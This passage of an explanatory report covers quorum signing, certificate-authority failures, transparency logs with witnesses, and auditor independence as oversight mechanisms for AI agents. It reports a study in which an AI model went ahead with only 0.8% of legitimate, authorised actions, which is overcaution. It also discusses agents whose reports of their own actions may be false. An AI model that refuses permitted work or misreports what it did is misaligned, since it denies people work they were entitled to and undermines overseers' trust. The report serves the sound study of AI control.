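*AIREP* covers what happens after approval by keeping separate records of the decision, the instruction, the execution and the observed effect. A verifier can compare the hash of the authorised action with the hash of the action that the executor reports. A match shows that the executor reported the authorised action, but the report may still be false. In the hospital case, a signed approval to email the patient's doctor would not show that the agent emailed the doctor.

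### Panels with quorums and vetoes

In Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme, each service attests to a different fact. Other proposals have several evaluators judge the same request, so one evaluator's mistake doesn't necessarily decide the outcome.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a panel of seven evaluators for changes to cloud systems. Two check policy, two check what depends on the affected resource, one assesses risk, one simulates the change and one refers cases to a human. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two of these five classes, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three. For protected resources, the dependency checkers and the human referral each have a veto. If a request gets neither enough approvals nor a rejection, the system escalates it.

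Under a k-of-n rule with vetoes, approval still takes k members, but any member with a veto can block it alone. Vetoes therefore suit members who tend to err on the side of caution and whose refusals the organisation can tolerate.

He and Yu tested their prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe or malformed. The full prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400, while a simple policy check let 336 through. When they let a single evaluator approve requests, 61 of 200 cases with malformed evaluator output would have passed. In 300 of the 2,400 cases, the misuse came after the panel had approved a request. A separate component issues a temporary credential for only the approved action, and it refused all 300 attempts to use a credential for a different action or resource or after it had expired. The average decision took 58 milliseconds.

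The perfect score shows that the code enforced its rules against known kinds of failure, but it doesn't show that the rules would catch unfamiliar ones, as He and Yu note. They also don't report how many of the 7,600 acceptable requests the panel wrongly refused.

In a later proposal, *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) use language models as evaluators. Each model has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and signs its vote together with hashes of the proposed change and the evidence for it. The system weights each approval by the model's past reliability and its confidence. Riskier changes need a higher weighted total and a larger panel, of up to seven models. Models in critical roles can veto a change if they reject it with enough confidence.

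The panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes (about 2 of 600 trials) and wrongly rejected 3.1% of safe ones in synthetic scenarios not used for tuning. A single agent approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and a panel whose members all used the same AI model did no better. Removing the vetoes raised unsafe approvals to 3.7% and lowered wrongful rejections only slightly, to 2.6%. The median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes to 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones.

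The gap between 18.5% and 0.3% probably overstates the benefit of voting. The single agent reviewed its own proposal, so the gap also includes the benefit of independent review. He and Yu did not test an independent reviewer working alone. They also wrote the scenarios and decided which ones were unsafe.

| Proposal | What a request needs | Built | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salfeld-Nebgen | Attestations from three services and a fixed policy | Proof of concept | No |
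| He and Yu, mixed panel | Three or four approvals and, for protected resources, no veto | Prototype | 10,000 synthetic requests |
| He and Yu, panel of language models | Enough weighted approvals and no veto | Prototype | 370 synthetic scenarios, five trials each |

Both panels run inside one organisation, which chooses the evaluators and operates the system that counts their votes. The tests therefore measure protection against mistakes. They provide little evidence about protection against a company that wants a bad change to pass, which is the problem outside signers are supposed to solve.

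Requiring a quorum can also block useful work. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents synthetic tasks such as paying a $100 expense claim. The agent saw a message that the expense had been approved but could not see whether this was true. Each task had two versions with the same message, one in which it was true and one in which it was false. If the agent requested payment, the payment tool checked for unexpired signatures, tied to that claim and action, from enough different signers. The signing rules included a single signer, two required signers and any two of three.

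Under the two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 went ahead with only 0.8% of the legitimate actions. Zhu and colleagues call this a possible downside of the rule. They do not report how often Claude went ahead with legitimate actions under a single signer, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the rule and how much from the model's caution.

In a separate test, Llama 4 Maverick completed every legitimate action under all three rules. That result may be too favourable because Claude and a third model, Nemotron, failed a preliminary check of their behaviour and did not take part. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the check could exclude models for being cautious.

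## How certificate authorities failed and who removed them

Signing by outsiders is mostly a proposal in AI oversight, but web browsers have depended on it since the 1990s. Several of the signers, called certificate authorities, have failed, and browser makers have removed them.

When someone opens their webmail, the browser receives a public key and must check that it belongs to the mail provider and not to an eavesdropper. It does this using a certificate, a statement of which key belongs to which website, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. According to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Chrome verifies that an authority it recognises issued the certificate, and users may see a warning if none did. The list of recognised authorities is called a root store. The major makers of browsers and operating systems run root programmes, which decide which authorities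 join or leave the list.

### One signature from any authority

A browser accepts a certificate for any website from any authority in its root store, which is a 1-of-n rule. *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, put the number of companies in the system in the hundreds. A website's owner can't protect visitors by choosing a careful authority, because an attacker can get a false certificate for the site from any careless one.

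Suppose each of 100 authorities independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each member of a 3-of-5 committee has the same 1% chance, the chance that three or more are compromised is about one in 100,000. Failures with a shared cause would raise the committee's risk.

The 1-of-n rule does make certificates easy to get. A site would go without one only if every authority refused, and customers of an authority that closes can buy from another.

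### DigiNotar and the false Google certificate

DigiNotar was a small Dutch authority that sold certificates under its own brand and also issued them for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate scheme. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to sign false certificates. Fox-IT, the security firm DigiNotar hired to investigate, counted 531 of them in its first findings (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*). The names on them included Google, Facebook, Skype, Microsoft's update service, the CIA and Mossad. Browsers would have accepted these certificates even if the organisations had never dealt with DigiNotar.

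Someone used one of the false Google certificates to pose as Google to people in Iran. Fox-IT found that about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them Iranian, had checked whether this certificate was still valid. Prins warned that the attacker could have read users' email and copied their login cookies, which would also have given the attacker access to older messages and other Google services.

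The validity check did not protect these users. To check whether a certificate is valid, a browser sends the certificate's serial number to the authority that issued it. At the time, DigiNotar's server normally returned "good" for any number it had not revoked, even one it had no record of. The false Google certificate was missing from DigiNotar's records, so DigiNotar could not have found it by checking them, just as a regulator cannot find a missing entry by reading a company's log.

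DigiNotar detected an intrusion on 19 June 2011 and never told the government, according to a letter from two ministers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, 2011). According to Prins, staff found and revoked 128 false certificates on 19 July and revoked about 200 more over the next ten days. The public learned nothing until 29 August, 41 days after staff found the first false certificates.

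A Gmail user in Iran raised the alarm on 27 August, posting on a Google forum that Chrome had shown a warning about the certificate. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites used, so it could catch a false certificate for Gmail but not one for Skype. Germany's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart two days later.

### What the audits had said

DigiNotar had passed its audits. De Bruijn's *Independent Auditors' Report* (2008), written for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave a favourable opinion on one class of DigiNotar's website certificates, apart from a missing field. De Bruijn also warned that errors or fraud might go undetected.

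The last audit before the crisis dated from March 2011. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's audit service, found that every public body involved had relied on the auditor. Auditors fully examined an authority only once every three years, made partial checks in between, and never came unannounced. Some looked mainly at management procedures and others also tested the technology, but the government's supervisors gave this difference little weight. OPTA, the telecoms regulator, usually requested the audit report around August and had not yet asked for the one from March.

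According to OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), Dutch law presumed that an authority with a valid audit certificate met the requirements for "qualified" certificates, which are used for legally recognised electronic signatures. OPTA did not supervise website certificates. When DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee argued that the audits had never objected to one of the weaknesses OPTA cited, OPTA replied that the lack of an objection did not prove compliance. It also held that DigiNotar would have breached a security requirement even if nobody had broken in, so at least some of the faults were probably there for an auditor to find.

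van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, lists lack of oversight among the weaknesses that turned the problem into a disaster. On paper DigiNotar had plenty of overseers, including a policy ministry, a government agency, a regulator, an auditor and a council that accredited the auditor. But they all depended on one inspection, so adding overseers had not added any checks.

### Removing a signer that a state depends on

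When a browser maker removes an authority from its root store, the authority's legitimate certificates stop working along with the fraudulent ones. DigiNotar had issued tens of thousands of legitimate certificates. Dutch ministers feared that abruptly ending trust in them would break automatic connections between computers and seriously disrupt public services and businesses.

Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis* describes how the government gained time by withdrawing its trust in DigiNotar on the night of 2 September and taking over the company's certificate operations. One aim was to keep browser makers from rejecting every certificate under the Dutch state's name, including those from other suppliers.

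Microsoft planned to block DigiNotar's certificates in a Windows update on 6 September. At the Dutch government's request, it made the update optional in the Netherlands for a week. Microsoft had hesitated to agree because it feared falling behind companies that blocked the certificates immediately. It also backed out of a joint press release because it did not want to appear to let a government make its security decisions. The delay protected Dutch services, but during that week computers without the update still trusted an authority publicly known to be compromised.

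The government declared DigiD, the login for Dutch public services, safe again on 6 September. The vehicle authority could not connect to post offices, and Amsterdam had problems after the Windows update. The government formed seven specialist teams to help municipalities. Lawyers still had about 13,000 certificates to replace. Payments, Schiphol airport and the national railway were not disrupted.

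OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September with about 24 hours' notice. Notaries and bailiffs had good reason to want trustworthy signatures, but they could not work without certificates. Their professional bodies went to court to keep the certificates from the compromised signer valid until replacements arrived, and lost.

### Authorities that broke the rules

DigiNotar was the victim of a crime, although it hid the crime. Browser makers removed later authorities for their own conduct.

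WoSign, a Chinese authority, issued certificates without proper checks. One customer who controlled only a personal page under GitHub's name obtained a certificate for GitHub itself. WoSign backdated certificates to evade browsers' deadline for retiring an old hash function, and it secretly bought another authority, StartCom. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, investigated in public and then stopped trusting new certificates from both. It also stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. StartCom's owner later separated it from WoSign, but browser makers did not trust it again, and it closed.

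Symantec was harder to remove. By Google's count, it had issued more than 30% of the certificates that were valid in January 2015. Two years later, the researcher Andrew Ayer searched public certificate logs and found certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Google then concluded that Symantec had let other companies issue certificates with too little supervision, and cast doubt on at least 30,000 of them. Symantec called this exaggerated and said 127 certificates were faulty. It sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert, while Chrome was phasing out Symantec's certificates.

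Symantec's size gave its customers more time to replace their certificates. *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) notes that removing a larger authority used to take longer and be more complex. Chrome can now remove an authority with less disruption by rejecting only certificates whose earliest timestamp from a public log falls after a chosen date. Websites can keep using their existing certificates until they expire, and the authority cannot avoid the cutoff by backdating new ones because the logs write the timestamps.

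Google used a cut-off date against Entrust in 2024, after a series of rule breaches that Mozilla and outside experts had documented in public incident reports. Many of the faults were technical, but Entrust was slow to revoke the affected certificates and had broken earlier promises to improve. Google gave similar reasons in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) for dropping Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. It cited compliance failures and unkept commitments, but no false certificate that had harmed anyone.

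| Authority | Public case began | Sanction announced | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 29 August 2011 | Within days | Blocked, with a week's delay for Windows in the Netherlands |
| WoSign and StartCom | August 2016 | October 2016 | Accepted at first, phased out in 2017 |
| Symantec | January 2017 | March 2017 | Phased out by October 2018 |
| Entrust | Spring 2024 | June 2024 | Accepted until expiry; new ones refused from November 2024 |
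| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Over the preceding year | 30 May 2025 | Accepted until expiry; new ones refused after 31 July 2025 |

Ryan Hurst, a researcher who has worked with certificate authorities for over two decades, estimates in *Two certificate authorities booted* that one is removed about every 15 months.

### Who found the failures and who could act on them

No auditor's report seems to have triggered any of these removals, although auditors were the only watchers the certificate authorities paid. The first warning about DigiNotar came from an ordinary user, the first about WoSign from a customer, and the first about Symantec from an independent researcher. After DigiNotar, ministers told the Tweede Kamer that OPTA would discuss with PricewaterhouseCoopers and KPMG what audits could contribute.

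Outsiders could find faults because anyone can inspect a certificate, but they could not punish the authority that issued it. Browser makers could, and they used the outsiders' findings. AppViewX's *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority* lists public logs, forums and disclosures among the evidence that Google considers.

This leaves a few browser makers as an unelected committee. A site owner wants a certificate that works in every major browser, so each of the largest browser makers has something close to a veto over an authority's business. Google also runs its own authority, so it judges its competitors.

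Browser makers also use this power when nobody has misbehaved. According to Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, Chrome's February 2025 policy bars the owner of a root certificate in its store from using that root for any other purpose anywhere, such as signing email or software. DigiCert told customers in *Google Chrome Root Removal* that Chrome would drop three DigiCert roots on 1 July 2026 because of the requirement for dedicated roots.

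Defenders of the arrangement can answer that browser makers act in public and have their own users to protect. Google publishes its reasons and dates for removing authorities. Symantec contested them openly, and Google changed its first plan after months of public discussion. An organisation that disagrees with Google can install a rejected authority's root on its own computers, and Chrome will then accept it. Browser makers expose their users to eavesdropping if they keep a bad authority and break websites for them if they remove one too hastily, and Microsoft faced both risks in September 2011.

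Public criticism is not equal to a right of appeal, however. OPTA had to hold a hearing for DigiNotar's trustee, and Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013) reviewed OPTA's decision. A browser maker does not have to offer a certificate authority a hearing or a review. But the court ruled 20 months after the removal, and users in Iran could not have waited that long. The defence is stronger for removals, where a certificate authority can dispute the evidence against it, than for general policies, which it can only follow or leave.

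### What carries over to AI attesters

A rule that lets an AI company hire any auditor from an approved list is also a 1-of-n rule. It may be weaker than the web's version, because the company picks its own auditor and can look for the most lenient one. Requiring approval from three of five named bodies removes that choice.

Cut-off dates would be useful too. Suppose the regulator in the hospital case drops the insurer for signing false entries. The other four bodies can still reach three signatures, although two absences are now enough to stop them. Older entries are more difficult, because any signed by the insurer and only two others would be left with two valid signatures. The regulator could keep accepting the insurer's signatures from before a cut-off date, but only if someone else had recorded when the insurer made them. If the committee used FROST, the regulator could not tell from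 the signatures which entries the insurer had helped to sign.

False statements about AI would be harder to catch. Chrome could compare the false certificate with a list of Google's real keys, but no such list exists for a claim that a model passed a safety test. To check the claim, someone would have to repeat the test or obtain independent records of it.

Replacing an attester could also take longer. A website can often get a new certificate within minutes, but a new auditor of a frontier model needs specialist staff and access to the company's systems. If only two or three organisations can do the work, a regulator may tolerate a bad one for the same reason that browsers gave Symantec's customers so much time to replace their certificates.

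A browser maker can drop a certificate authority with a software update, without asking the authority or its customers. The hospital's regulator could change its own list of signers, though it might have to defend the change in court as OPTA did. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose does not exist yet.

Removing signers is hardest when an AI chip acts on instructions signed by any three of five committee members. If changing the list of signers also takes three signatures, three colluding members can block their own removal. The chip's designers could let an outsider change the list, but that outsider would then control the committee.

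## Public logs and the witnesses who check them

Chrome's built-in list of keys exposed DigiNotar's false Google certificate, but most other websites had no such protection. Google later developed Certificate Transparency, which puts certificates in public logs where a site's owner can look for ones they never requested. These transparency logs are append-only records, built so that outsiders can detect deletions or alterations.

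### A tree of four certificates

A log operator could publish a single hash of the whole log, but anyone checking one certificate would then have to download all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. With four certificates, the operator builds it as follows:

- Hash each certificate to get h1, h2, h3 and h4.
- Join h1 and h2 and hash the result to get h12. Do the same with h3 and h4 to get h34.
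- Join h12 and h34 and hash the result to get the root.

Changing any certificate changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time to produce a signed tree head.

Suppose an auditor has certificate 3 and wants to know whether the log contains it. The operator sends h4 and h12. The auditor hashes the certificate to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34. If the result equals the signed root, the certificate is in the tree. This inclusion proof takes two hashes for four entries and about 20 for a million, because doubling the log adds only one hash.

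A consistency proof shows that a later tree extends an earlier one. Suppose the auditor kept the tree head from when the log had three entries. Its root was the hash of h12 and h3. The operator now sends h12, h3 and h4. The auditor rebuilds the old root from h12 and h3, and the new root from h12 and the hash of h3 and h4. If both match the signed roots, the first three certificates have not changed. If the operator had replaced certificate 2, h12 would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

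### Who submits, who monitors and who acts

Certificate authorities submit their certificates to the logs, and monitoring companies read the logs and report anomalies, according to *Certificate Transparency*, the home page of the small log operator IPng Networks. A log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it receives, as a promise to add the certificate to its tree. Browsers reject certificates that come with too few timestamps.

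Firefox has enforced this on desktop computers since version 135 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs timestamps from two different log operators, and a longer-lived one needs three timestamps (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). Mozilla recognises the logs on Chromium's list, so Google's choice of logs also applies to Firefox.

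A site owner who finds a false certificate can ask the authority to revoke it, and browser makers can remove the authority, as they did with Symantec. Browsers also enforce the timestamp rule automatically. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) reports that 16 authorities mishandled a changeover to new logs within a week. Some or all major browsers rejected the resulting certificates and warned visitors that their connection was not private.

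Logs fail as well. In September 2025, IPng Networks retired a log after a software bug put incorrect data into two entries in its tree (van Pelt, 2025, *Retire halloumi2026h2*). The operator of an append-only log cannot correct an existing entry, so IPng had to start a replacement. Browsers had not yet added IPng's logs to their trusted lists.

Outsiders found other faults. Google's Chrome team told the certificate authority Sectigo that one of its logs had fallen below the required 99% availability (Stradling, 2025, *Tiger2025h2 submission failures in early September*). An outside monitor reported that a new log at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was missing data. Valenta (2025) acknowledged in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* that Cloudflare's own monitor had recorded the fault but sent no alert.

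Most log closures are routine, because operators split their logs by the certificates' expiry dates and shut each part down once its certificates have expired. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) describes one such part that closed in January 2026 with 100% uptime and left a downloadable archive.

### One log, two trees

Inclusion and consistency proofs do not stop a log operator from equivocating, which means signing two conflicting statements and showing each to different people. Suppose a log has three entries. The operator builds one tree whose fourth entry is a harmless certificate and another whose fourth entry is a false certificate for a webmail site. It shows the second tree only to the person whose email it wants to read. Both trees extend the same three entries, so every proof succeeds. The site's owner, who monitors the first tree, never sees the false certificate.

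Anyone who obtains both signed tree heads can prove the fraud, because the heads have the same tree size but different roots. Some remedies bring the two heads together for comparison, while others increase the number of parties who must take part in the fraud.

Users and auditors can gossip, which means exchanging the tree heads they have received. Anyone can join in, but gossip exposes the fraud only after the victim has accepted the certificate, and an attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can block the exchange. Looking up certificates in logs can also reveal which sites a person visits.

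Requiring timestamps from several logs makes the fraud harder but does not involve comparing any trees. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that an attacker with the keys of any one certificate authority and any two logs could defeat Certificate Transparency.

Syta and colleagues propose using witnesses, independent parties that check a log's current state against its past and sign it. A browser that requires witness signatures is protected before it accepts a certificate, without having to contact anyone. But witnessing cannot be open to everyone, because an attacker could then enrol any number of fake witnesses. Syta and colleagues therefore see gossip as a useful complement.

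### How CoSi works

Syta and colleagues call their protocol CoSi. The log's operator, or any other authority that signs statements, sends each new statement to its witnesses before publishing it. For a log, each witness checks that the sequence number has gone up and that the new record contains the correct hash of the previous one. It can also check that the stated time is not minutes or hours off. Ideally, the witness also publishes its own copy of what it signed.

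A witness to a software release might need hours to rebuild the program from its source code. For slow checks like this, Syta and colleagues suggest collecting two signatures, one attesting that the witness has seen the statement and the other that the witness has validated it. A witness that runs out of time gives only the first. The hospital's regulator could use the same distinction to separate entries it has received from entries it has checked.

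The authority can go ahead no matter how many witnesses are absent. The signature records who was absent, and each relying party decides whether enough witnesses signed. When nearly everyone signs, the signature takes less than 100 bytes. In the worst case it needs one extra bit per witness, for a total of about 1,100 bytes with 8,192 witnesses.

CoSi can collect signatures from thousands of witnesses because it arranges them in a tree, where each witness combines the signatures from the branches below it. With 8,192 witnesses, signing took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. Syta and colleagues tested up to 33,825 witnesses, all simulated on 32 machines with a 200-millisecond round trip between any two. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, and a method based on shares of a common key became impractical beyond about 32.

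Adding CoSi to Google's log software took one person less than a week and required changes to about 315 lines of code. The experiment did not involve persuading thousands of organisations to run witnesses. CoSi also lets the authority choose its own witnesses, although a relying party can decide which of them to count.

### How many witnesses prevent two trees

A majority of witnesses is not always enough to stop equivocation. Suppose a log needs signatures from three of five witnesses. The operator shows one tree to witnesses A, B and C and a conflicting tree to C, D and E. If C is corrupt and signs both, each tree has the required three signatures, even though the other four witnesses are honest. The operator therefore needs only one corrupt witness to equivocate, compared with three to get enough signatures on a tree that every honest witness would reject.

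Any two groups of k witnesses out of n share at least 2k − n members, so a dishonest operator needs at least that many corrupt witnesses to get two conflicting trees signed.

| Rule | Corrupt witnesses needed for two conflicting trees | Witnesses who can block signing |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | 3 |

Syta and colleagues give the standard condition that a committee needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses and 2f + 1 signatures to tolerate f corrupt witnesses and still be able to sign without them. Tolerating even one corrupt witness therefore takes four witnesses and a threshold of three. The hospital's 3-of-5 rule cannot tolerate even one if the company wants to show the regulator one log and the patient another.

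### What a witness leaves unchecked

*tlog witness*, a witness specification now in use, sets out the test. The log operator sends a new tree head and a proof that it extends the last one the witness signed. The witness must refuse if the proof fails, or if the two trees have the same size but different roots. It may keep the failed request as possible evidence of misconduct. If both checks pass, it stores the new tree head and signs it.

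None of these steps involves reading an entry, so the same witness can serve logs of certificates, software or AI records, as transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* describes. But the steps can't detect a false certificate. Syta and colleagues accept that often only the certificate authority has the information to tell which key belongs to a site. A witness makes the false entry public, but someone else has to notice that it is false.

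If the five bodies in the hospital case became witnesses, each could sign one tree head an hour instead of every entry. The company could no longer alter an old entry unnoticed. It could still record a false recipient. It could also leave an email out, as with any log it fills by itself.

### The witnesses running in 2026

Sigsum, a free-software project for logging signed checksums of files, has witnesses in production. A checksum is a hash that identifies a file. Software developers can see in the log every checksum signed with their key, including any signed by someone who stole it. Sigsum designed the system so that users can check, without contacting a server, that a checksum was logged and witnessed.

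Sigsum's first production policy names two logs and three witnesses (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis each run one witness, and the first two also run the logs. All three companies have the same parent, which Rudberg calls a weakness. One of the project's test policies requires two of three witnesses, which Sigsum chose for reliability.

ArmoredWitness, another network, can serve many logs, but a single Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for it, according to transparency.dev. TrustFabric also runs newer witnesses for development and staging, the last stage of testing before production. Google was still preparing its production witness in 2026. IPng Networks has a testing witness and a staging witness, but no launch date for a production one. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes one more staging server, whose uptime alerts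 do not reach anyone's phone. IPng Networks tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs, so capacity does not seem to be the obstacle.

Chrome will require at least two signatures on a new kind of certificate, one from the authority that issued it and one from a mirror, according to Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*. A mirror checks a log as a witness does and also keeps a public copy of its entries. Signatures that resist quantum computers are large, so Google (2026) plans to replace the usual chain of signatures with compact proofs from a Merkle tree. For a more compact version of the certificate, Chrome's servers will check for mirroring on the user's behalf. Production use should begin in 2027.

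An organisation other than the authority must run the mirror. DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, expects this to give about as much transparency as the present system. An authority and one mirror operator could still collude to sign a tree that neither publishes. Under the present rules, issuing a secret certificate requires an authority and two log operators, one of which may be the authority itself.

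DeBlasio explains that finding enough log capacity has been difficult for years because operators have little to gain from running logs. Google therefore expects certificate authorities, at least at first, to run mirrors that all other authorities can use. Chrome will monitor both logs and mirrors, and Clements lists a target of 99% uptime over 30 days.

The rules for keeping entries suit certificates better than AI records. The new certificates will last at most 47 days, and Clements requires entries to stay available for only 14 days after a certificate expires. A hospital patient who complained a year later would need a log that kept entries much longer.

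### Logs of AI software

Some private AI services already use public logs, mainly to show which software handles people's data. WhatsApp users can ask Meta's AI models to summarise their messages. The models run in trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a server designed to keep even its operator from reading the data inside. The user's phone first obtains a remote attestation of the server's software and compares it with a public log, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026). If the software is not in the log, the phone doesn't connect.

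The log covers programs and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security review that Meta commissioned, says the log also holds hashes of the prompts given to the models. With these entries, Meta cannot swap in a different model or prompt without either failing the check or leaving a public trace.

Someone still has to work out what the logged software does. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, another security review, rated as a high-severity problem that outsiders could not rebuild the server images to check whether they came from the published source code. A researcher could still confirm that an image was in the log. The reviewers also found that one of the checks against the log might fail silently.

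Cloudflare runs the log, so Meta does not keep the record of its own software. But Meta's description of the connection does not mention a separate witness for Cloudflare's log. If the two companies colluded, or someone stole the necessary keys, a phone could receive a valid proof from a tree that nobody else had seen. Meta routes the connection through a third-party relay that hides the user's IP address, which makes it harder to target a particular person this way.

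Apple made a similar promise for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its devices. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's commitment to publish the software of every production build and list it in an append-only log. Apple's devices send data only to servers that can attest to running listed software. One design goal in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* is that an attacker should not be able to target specific users. A log that showed one user a different tree would undermine that goal.

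Apple promises that researchers can inspect the software, but not that a device will wait for an outside witness's signature. Apple (2026) also published a report on its controls over how it sets up these servers, covering May 2025 to April 2026. Such a report assesses a company's procedures over a period, whereas a witness would check each new tree head.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a log of individual AI decisions. When a public agency uses a model to score a grant application, the server would sign a record that links the application, the model, the scoring rules and the result. The agency would keep these records in a tamper-evident log, and an independent auditor or appeals board could verify the record behind a disputed score. Bicakci stresses that a valid record would show which model and rules produced the score,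 but not that the score was fair.

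## How independent the signers are

A k-of-n rule requires a minimum number of keys to sign, but it protects against forgery and error only if the keys belong to parties that don't fail together. One organisation may hold several of the keys. Separate organisations may also rely on the same AI model or the same make of chip.

### Nine keys on the Ronin bridge

The company Sky Mavis created the Ronin blockchain for its online game, Axie Infinity. A "bridge" lets players move funds between Ronin and the larger Ethereum network. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), five of nine validators, the computers that held the signing keys, had to approve each deposit or withdrawal.

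Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Axie DAO, an online collective linked to the game, ran another. In November 2021 a surge of users overloaded the network, and Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could still obtain five signatures.

On 23 March 2022 an attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the US dollar, from Ronin in two transactions. Ronin's *Back to Building* states that the company had no proper system for tracking large outflows. Staff discovered the theft six days later, after a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

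The table counts parties instead of keys. Its last row assumes that Sky Mavis kept its four keys and that the other five had separate owners.

| Situation | Signatures needed | Fewest parties who can sign anything |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate owners | 5 | 5 |
| Sky Mavis holds four keys | 5 | 2 |
| Sky Mavis can also sign for Axie DAO | 5 | 1 |
| Sky Mavis holds four keys, higher threshold | 8 | 5 |

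After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five to eight and planned to add validators, as Fortune (2022) reported. It had chosen five because some validators fell behind the chain or got stuck while synchronising. Under the eight-of-nine rule, withdrawals stop if any two validators are absent, and a company with four keys can block withdrawals alone.

Ronin named its small number of validators as the root cause of its breach and later aimed to have 21 within three months. Adding validators helps only if other parties hold the new keys. If one company ran 11 of 21 validators under a majority rule, a single break-in at that company would still give an attacker enough keys to approve a transaction.

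The regulator in the hospital case could make the same mistake. Its list would still show five names and five keys if the insurer had bought the audit firm, or if the laboratory had once let the standards institute sign for it and never ended the arrangement. Sigsum's three witness companies also look like three separate parties, though they share a parent. Ronin could at least tell from the signatures which five validators' keys the attacker had used.

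### Grading an auditor's independence

Separate ownership is only part of independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote its own account |
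| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before the records are signed and witnessed |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components, and a separate route to the data | Someone who has compromised the hardware that attests to the records |

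An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one of the three protections. An audit gets 0 if the auditor runs the company's model on the company's own account of events, even if a regulator appointed the auditor with full legal access. If either side does not disclose which components it uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.

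If the company in the hospital case paid all five bodies, they would get a 2 for control. They would probably also get a 2 for evidence if their signatures were in an outside log, since the company could still write a false entry before they signed. But if all five used the company's AI model to check the entries, their overall grade would be 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how much such an audit might find. In one of their cases, an internal team uses the provider's logs and a second agent from the same model family to check an agent. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause that makes both agents miss the fault. The second agent then catches about 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. If the team reports 60% of what it catches, as they assume, it reports about 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed.

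This 5.9% follows from assumed inputs, and nobody has measured it in a real audit. It ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when Ghanem and Al-Bander vary the two main assumptions. It also covers only faults that show up in the provider's logs. If an operator rewrites the log afterwards, the model sets the audit's chance of finding out to zero, whatever the other inputs.

Using the lowest grade as the overall grade also has a drawback. In the model, an internal team with a 3 for both components and evidence detects at least 51.6% of every kind of fault, but it gets a lower overall grade than an audit with a 2 on all three scales, whose detection rate can fall to 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want audit reports to publish all three grades. Their model also has no term for false alarms, so it always favours more auditing.

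### Counting reviewers who make the same mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of false log entries. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same entry 1% of the time. The correlation between their misses, written ρ, is 0 in that case and 1 if they always miss the same entries. At ρ = 0.5, both miss 5.5% of false entries.

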